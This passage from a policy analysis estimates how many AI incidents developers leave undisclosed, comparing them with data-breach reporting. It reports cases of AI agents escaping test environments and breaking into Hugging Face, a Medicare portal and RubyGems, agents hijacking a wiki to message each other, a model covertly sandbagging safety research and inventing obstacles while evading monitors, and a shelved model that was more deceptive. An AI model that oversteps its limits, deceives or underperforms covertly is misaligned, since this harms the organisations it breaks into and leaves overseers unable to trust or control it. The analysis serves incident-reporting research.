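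The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. On 18 November, 59 days after the escape, the company described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It said it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI disclosed this quickly by the standards of breach notification, and included an embarrassing detail about how long it took to stop the model. But a report on one escape does not show how often others occurred. OpenAI's published accounts left out the total of more than 80, which became public only through California's complaint.

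The public learned of the next case from the press. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

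Those descriptions identify the problems but do not show how often they occurred or how much worse the model was than its predecessor. It is also unclear how long OpenAI had known the results before the press reported them. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because the failures appeared in tests and the company withheld the model. Catching the failures before release looks like a safety success, but other developers could still learn from the details.

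In November, OpenAI disclosed a problem that outsiders might have found almost impossible to detect. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was making AI more capable.

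The company's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so the difficulty of the safety tasks alone is unlikely to explain the result. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the research but did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI published these findings on 4 November. It had apparently released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September, so customers may have used the model for at least seven weeks before learning about the problem. The test results do not show how much real safety research the model had spoiled. Since nobody was hurt, this would count as a critical safety incident under California law only if the deception subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring and materially increased catastrophic risk.

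OpenAI appears so often in these examples partly because it disclosed so much and partly because California investigated it, so the examples cannot show whether it had more incidents than its competitors. A developer with no public incidents might have safer models, monitor them less closely, or publish less.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm caused by AI, much as the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected reports of data breaches. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public. Its editors group published reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search news articles.

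Both projects rely mainly on information that is already public, so they are best at recording harms that outsiders can see, such as self-driving car crashes, voice-cloning scams, and wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match. Victims, court cases or journalists make these events public even if the company that built the AI stays silent.

The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, and the OECD also tracks hazards that could lead to harm. The main obstacle to recording near misses is that those inside a company usually have no victim to complain and leave no visible damage. Unless the developer or an employee reveals one, there is no article for an editor or a search program to find.

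Some of OpenAI's incidents would have been easier than others to find for such a database. Hugging Face could have revealed the July attack without OpenAI's cooperation. The September escape was much less visible, and outsiders might never have heard about it if OpenAI had not disclosed it. They would have been even less likely to notice that a model was quietly doing poor safety research, since most of OpenAI's own monitors had missed it.

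The number of entries also depends on how editors divide up events. California's complaint could become one incident about OpenAI's testing practices, or several about the separate attacks it describes. Most of the more than 80 losses of control could not get their own entries, because the public does not know when they happened, which systems they affected or what harm they caused.

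## Whether the cybersecurity figures apply to AI developers

AI developers have much the same reasons to keep incidents quiet as companies that lose personal data. The breach record is therefore good reason to expect that AI developers leave many known incidents undisclosed, but it is hard to estimate from it how many. Depending on the multiplier, ten disclosed incidents could represent 16 incidents or about 330.

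### Why the figures might carry over

Companies in Australia and Canada concealed a high share of incidents because outsiders didn't know about them, disclosure would hurt the companies, and silence would do them little harm unless somebody found out. A developer whose model escapes from a test environment is in the same position, because the logs and the staff who read them are inside the company.

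Disclosure can also bring legal trouble in both fields. OpenAI published accounts of several incidents that the law may not have required it to report, and California later sued the company. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer, who favours a narrow reporting scheme, said that incident reports could lead to litigation. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, replied that a company with a record of learning from incidents can more easily show a court that it acted reasonably. But companies could have made the same argument about data breaches, and the prospect of lawsuits still seems to have kept many from disclosing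 them.

AI developers also judge for themselves whether an incident meets the legal threshold, as companies do under the risk-of-harm exemption and the materiality test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine US industries and found that companies exploit vague thresholds. Car manufacturers told regulators that certain defects were unrelated to safety, and one later recalled its cars for those defects. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used this to avoid reporting thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim take this example from Kesari, who found that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole.

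OpenAI has been similarly selective in what it reports to the European Union. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It eventually reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message each other. The European Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

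OpenAI may have sincerely believed it had no duty to report the RubyGems incident, since the EU's definition is unclear. Canada's inspectors likewise found telecoms that had probably misjudged a risk rather than set out to hide it. Regulators don't learn about an incident whether a company misjudges it or hides it.

### Which industry to learn from

The Federation of American Scientists and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, draw different lessons from cybersecurity about how AI incidents should be reported. The Federation proposes a voluntary national hub modelled on the US government's cybersecurity work. It argues that information about AI incidents is similarly scattered across the country and many sectors, and that federal agencies already know how to handle sensitive data. CSET notes that the government has increasingly replaced voluntary cybersecurity standards with mandatory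 reporting. It also found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that nuclear power and aviation are better comparisons for AI, because their rules make it easy to decide what counts as an incident and include events that could have led to harm but did not. In 2024, for example, a US nuclear utility notified its regulator because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours.

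*Beyond Training* (2026) also favours aviation for incident reporting. It cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate reporting from legal liability and set up independent investigators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on both aviation and cybersecurity. The two positions overlap, since Ali and Hicks cite cybersecurity research that recommends confidentiality, impunity and independence, the main features of aviation reporting.

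These arguments are mostly about how to design a reporting system, not how to estimate how much goes unreported without one. Aviation may be the best model for a new system because it got people to admit their mistakes, but that also makes it a poor guide to how AI developers behave now. Companies that decide for themselves whether to reveal embarrassing failures are a closer match, and cybersecurity has the best data on them.

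### Incidents that nobody outside notices

Outsiders often expose data breaches. A ransomware gang demands payment, a bank traces card fraud to one shop, or the police find stolen records for sale. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's systems, there may be no outsider with a reason to report it.

When a model breaks into an organisation's systems, even the organisation may not notice. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reached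 two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The Australian government didn't notice when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour, and told the government on 10 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). The public learned of it from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, about two weeks later. OpenAI then apologised for not notifying the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A strict reporting law could have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the earlier delay, because OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until August.

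Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems and announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But in late May one of its teams had seen models reach the open internet from their test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Those warnings were at Level 3 of the iceberg, known only inside the company. A report about them in June could have been more useful than any report on the attack.

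Automated monitors miss many failures even in commercial AI services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Customers of those services complain when something breaks. A research environment has far fewer people watching, so an incident that its monitors miss is more likely to stay hidden.

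AI developers have one advantage over most victims of data breaches because they often keep detailed transcripts of what their models did. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, months after the first had happened. But it started looking only because a competitor had disclosed an attack. It searched only for internet access during cybersecurity tests, so it would have missed a model that quietly did poor work.

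The breach multipliers cover only detected incidents, so they will underestimate the true total by more if AI developers miss a larger share of their incidents than other companies do.

### What counts as one incident

A company that loses customer data can usually estimate how many records were exposed. Jeffer Mangels (2026), a law firm, points out that the scope of an AI incident is much less clear. If someone tampers with a model's training, the model may make bad decisions about thousands of people without exposing any records.

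It is also unclear how to count repeated failures. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, along with where a near miss begins and how to count harm that one model causes in many places. Anthropic reported three incidents, but they involved six test runs, four of which hit the same organisation. In another run, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic's total could be three, six or more than 15. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which most people would call one incident. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control can't be compared with Anthropic's three unless both companies count in the same way.

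"Loss of control" and "deception" are also hard to define. Arnold and Llerena tried to determine whether the Hugging Face attack met the only part of California's definition that does not require actual harm. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest question was whether the attack showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer may need a full investigation to answer it, but a report is meant to prompt that investigation.

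A multiplier is meaningful only if both counts use the same definition. In Australia, the law later required reports of many of the breaches that organisations had been reporting voluntarily. AI companies are voluntarily disclosing incidents that the law probably doesn't cover. If developers disclosed ten incidents voluntarily and the state received reports of only two that met its definition, the multiplier would be 0.2, and the formula would give an impossible concealed share of minus 400%.

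### A few large companies

The breach counts in Australia and Canada covered thousands of organisations, so no single organisation's habits had much effect on the totals. There are far fewer AI developers. The European Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026), and only some of them train the most capable models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers covered by the frontier AI laws.

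With so few companies, one company's disclosure policy can determine the number of disclosed incidents. Suppose eight of ten disclosed incidents come from a developer that discloses everything, and two from developers that disclose one in six. The true number is 8 plus 12, or 20, but multiplying all ten by six gives 60. If the open developer stops disclosing, the public count falls from ten to two, even though its models behave as before.

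These companies are large, which is a reason to expect a low multiplier. In the insurance study by Sangari and colleagues, the under-reporting multiplier was close to one for the largest firms. Large Dutch companies were also more likely than small ones to tell the police about ransomware. California's duties for large frontier developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, and judging by the insurance figures, nearly every incident at a company that size becomes public.

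But large companies' breaches probably become public mainly because the law requires the companies to notify the many customers affected. An escape from a test environment may affect no customers. Ransomware is a better comparison because it often falls outside breach notification laws, and its under-reporting factor was about five times the average for companies of the same size. A low multiplier therefore makes sense for failures that users can see, but probably not for failures that stay inside the developer.

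The severity of hidden incidents is harder to predict. Amir and colleagues found that companies tended to withhold the attacks that would hurt their share price most, though this result depends on how the researchers grouped the attacks. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but its victim noticed it. If someone copied a developer's model weights, the developer's loss could be much larger, and possibly only the thief and the developer would know. Undisclosed incidents at AI developers could therefore include some of the most important ones.

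### What ten disclosed incidents would imply

Suppose AI developers voluntarily disclose ten incidents in a year. The table multiplies that number by figures from the breach record.

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | Implied total | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule, or stricter US state laws | 1.6 | 16 | 6 |
| Best guess for detected, reportable breaches | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| Canada | 6.0 | 60 | 50 |
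| Australia, all reports | 7.1 | 71 | 61 |
| Insurance claims | About 33 | About 330 | About 320 |

Misreading Australia's 712% as an increase would give 81 instead of 71.

None of these totals is a forecast. The 16 comes from companies that already had to disclose a lot, the 60 and 71 come from organisations of all sizes, and the 330 comes mostly from very small businesses. For companies as large as the leading AI developers, the same insurance study would give a total of about ten. The totals also don't predict how many reports California will receive, because most of the incidents might not meet the state's definition.

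Chance makes the totals even less certain. If incidents happen independently, a count of ten in one year is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year. With a multiplier of six, the implied total could be about 29 to 110.

AI incidents are unlikely to be independent, since one badly configured test environment can cause several, and one review of old transcripts can uncover them all at once. If the ten incidents came in two batches of five, the long-run average could be from about 1 to 36. Multiplying by six as before would then give a total between about 7 and 220.

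California's lawsuit allows a rough check against the AI industry. OpenAI has allegedly admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. By the end of September 2026, the public knew of at least five incidents in which OpenAI's agents went where they should not have, involving RubyGems, the German wiki, the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and the escape on 20 September. Dividing 80 by five gives a multiplier of 16, well above those for Australia and Canada.

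The ratio could be far too high, because the 80 may include brief escapes that did no harm. Albanese also mentioned three other government systems that an agent may have reached, and counting those as separate incidents would lower the ratio to ten. But the victims were the first to announce the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, so OpenAI volunteered fewer than five, which would raise the ratio. The lawsuit makes it hard to believe that large AI developers disclose nearly all incidents, which is what the insurance figures for large companies would suggest, but one lawsuit against one company can't establish a multiplier.

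### Figures from aviation, medicine and rail

Other industries give a similarly wide range. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At that rate, ten reported incidents would imply only 11 in total. The reports come from at least ten systems besides the main one, and air traffic staff alone account for 7% of them. A bird strike usually leaves physical evidence, several people may know about it, and it is rarely anyone's fault. An AI incident inside a developer usually has none of these advantages.

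The medical figures are closer to those for data breaches. Device manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices. If they would have reported nothing voluntarily, the duty multiplied the total number of reports by ten, so ten voluntary reports would imply 100 under a similar duty. The real multiplier is probably lower, since some manufacturers would presumably have reported anyway. It also covers only reported problems, not those that everyone missed or ignored.

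Aviation's best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot describes reporting that he briefly entered restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of his instructions. Nobody was hurt, and without his report the cause might have gone unrecorded. The reporting rate is unknown because nobody knows how many such mistakes pilots make.

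The US rail regulator copied the scheme and also hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads (3%) joined. Their share of incidents may be different, since railroads vary greatly in size. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

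Including near misses could matter more than the choice of multiplier. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI were similar, there could be as many as 3,000 near misses for every ten harmful incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording near misses in AI.

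### What the state breach laws suggest about future AI counts

The comparisons among US states suggest how the design of each new law will affect the number of AI incidents counted, but they cannot predict how many will happen. These comparisons concern breaches that became public, so they apply most directly to public lists of AI incidents.

Bisogni and colleagues estimated that making companies' breach letters public raised the number of known breaches by 43%, and Bisogni and Asghari later put the effect at 28%. Confidential notice to an attorney general made little or no difference. California and New York will keep individual AI incident reports confidential, and EU law does not require publication, so these laws should add few named incidents to public databases. California will publish an annual total from 2027, but without enough detail to match the reported incidents to known events.

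Confidentiality may still increase the number of reports that regulators receive. Bisogni and colleagues concluded that companies worry mainly about their reputations, and the public never saw most of the reports behind the sixfold increases in Australia and Canada. If AI developers have the same worries, regulators could learn much more about incidents while the public list barely changes.

The risk-of-harm exemption appeared to reduce known breaches by 21%, although that result was fragile. The AI laws exclude much more, since most of California's categories apply only after someone has suffered harm. California's first annual total is therefore likely to be very low and could be zero, even though developers had several serious incidents in 2026.

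The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports of autonomous cyberattacks, unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, and models getting around their developers' controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law under which three of the four kinds of reportable incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm.

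If either change becomes law, reports could rise from almost none to dozens in a year, judging by OpenAI's alleged losses of control. The rise would resemble Australia's in 2018, but much of it would come from the new definition, so it could not show how much developers had been hiding under the old one.

Other limits on these laws could lower the number of reported incidents as AI improves. California's law covers incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data does not confirm that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. More efficient training could bring increasingly capable models below it. The EU's reporting duty may not apply to models that a developer uses only internally, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report an attack by such models alone, even if they are its most capable. The Hugging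 Face attack involved an internal model, but the case for reporting it was stronger because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July.

Caps on penalties had no clear effect on the number of known breaches, so New York's higher maximum penalty for repeated violations is unlikely to reveal many more AI incidents than California's. New York's 72-hour deadline could matter more. Under the SEC's rule, companies with four business days to file often reported incidents before they knew whether these were material, and AI developers may do the same.

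Passing one more state breach law barely changed the number of known breaches, probably because most large companies were already subject to another state's law. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and the same few developers operate in all three states. The later AI laws will probably also reveal few new incidents, and anyone who adds the three states' totals could count the same incident three times.
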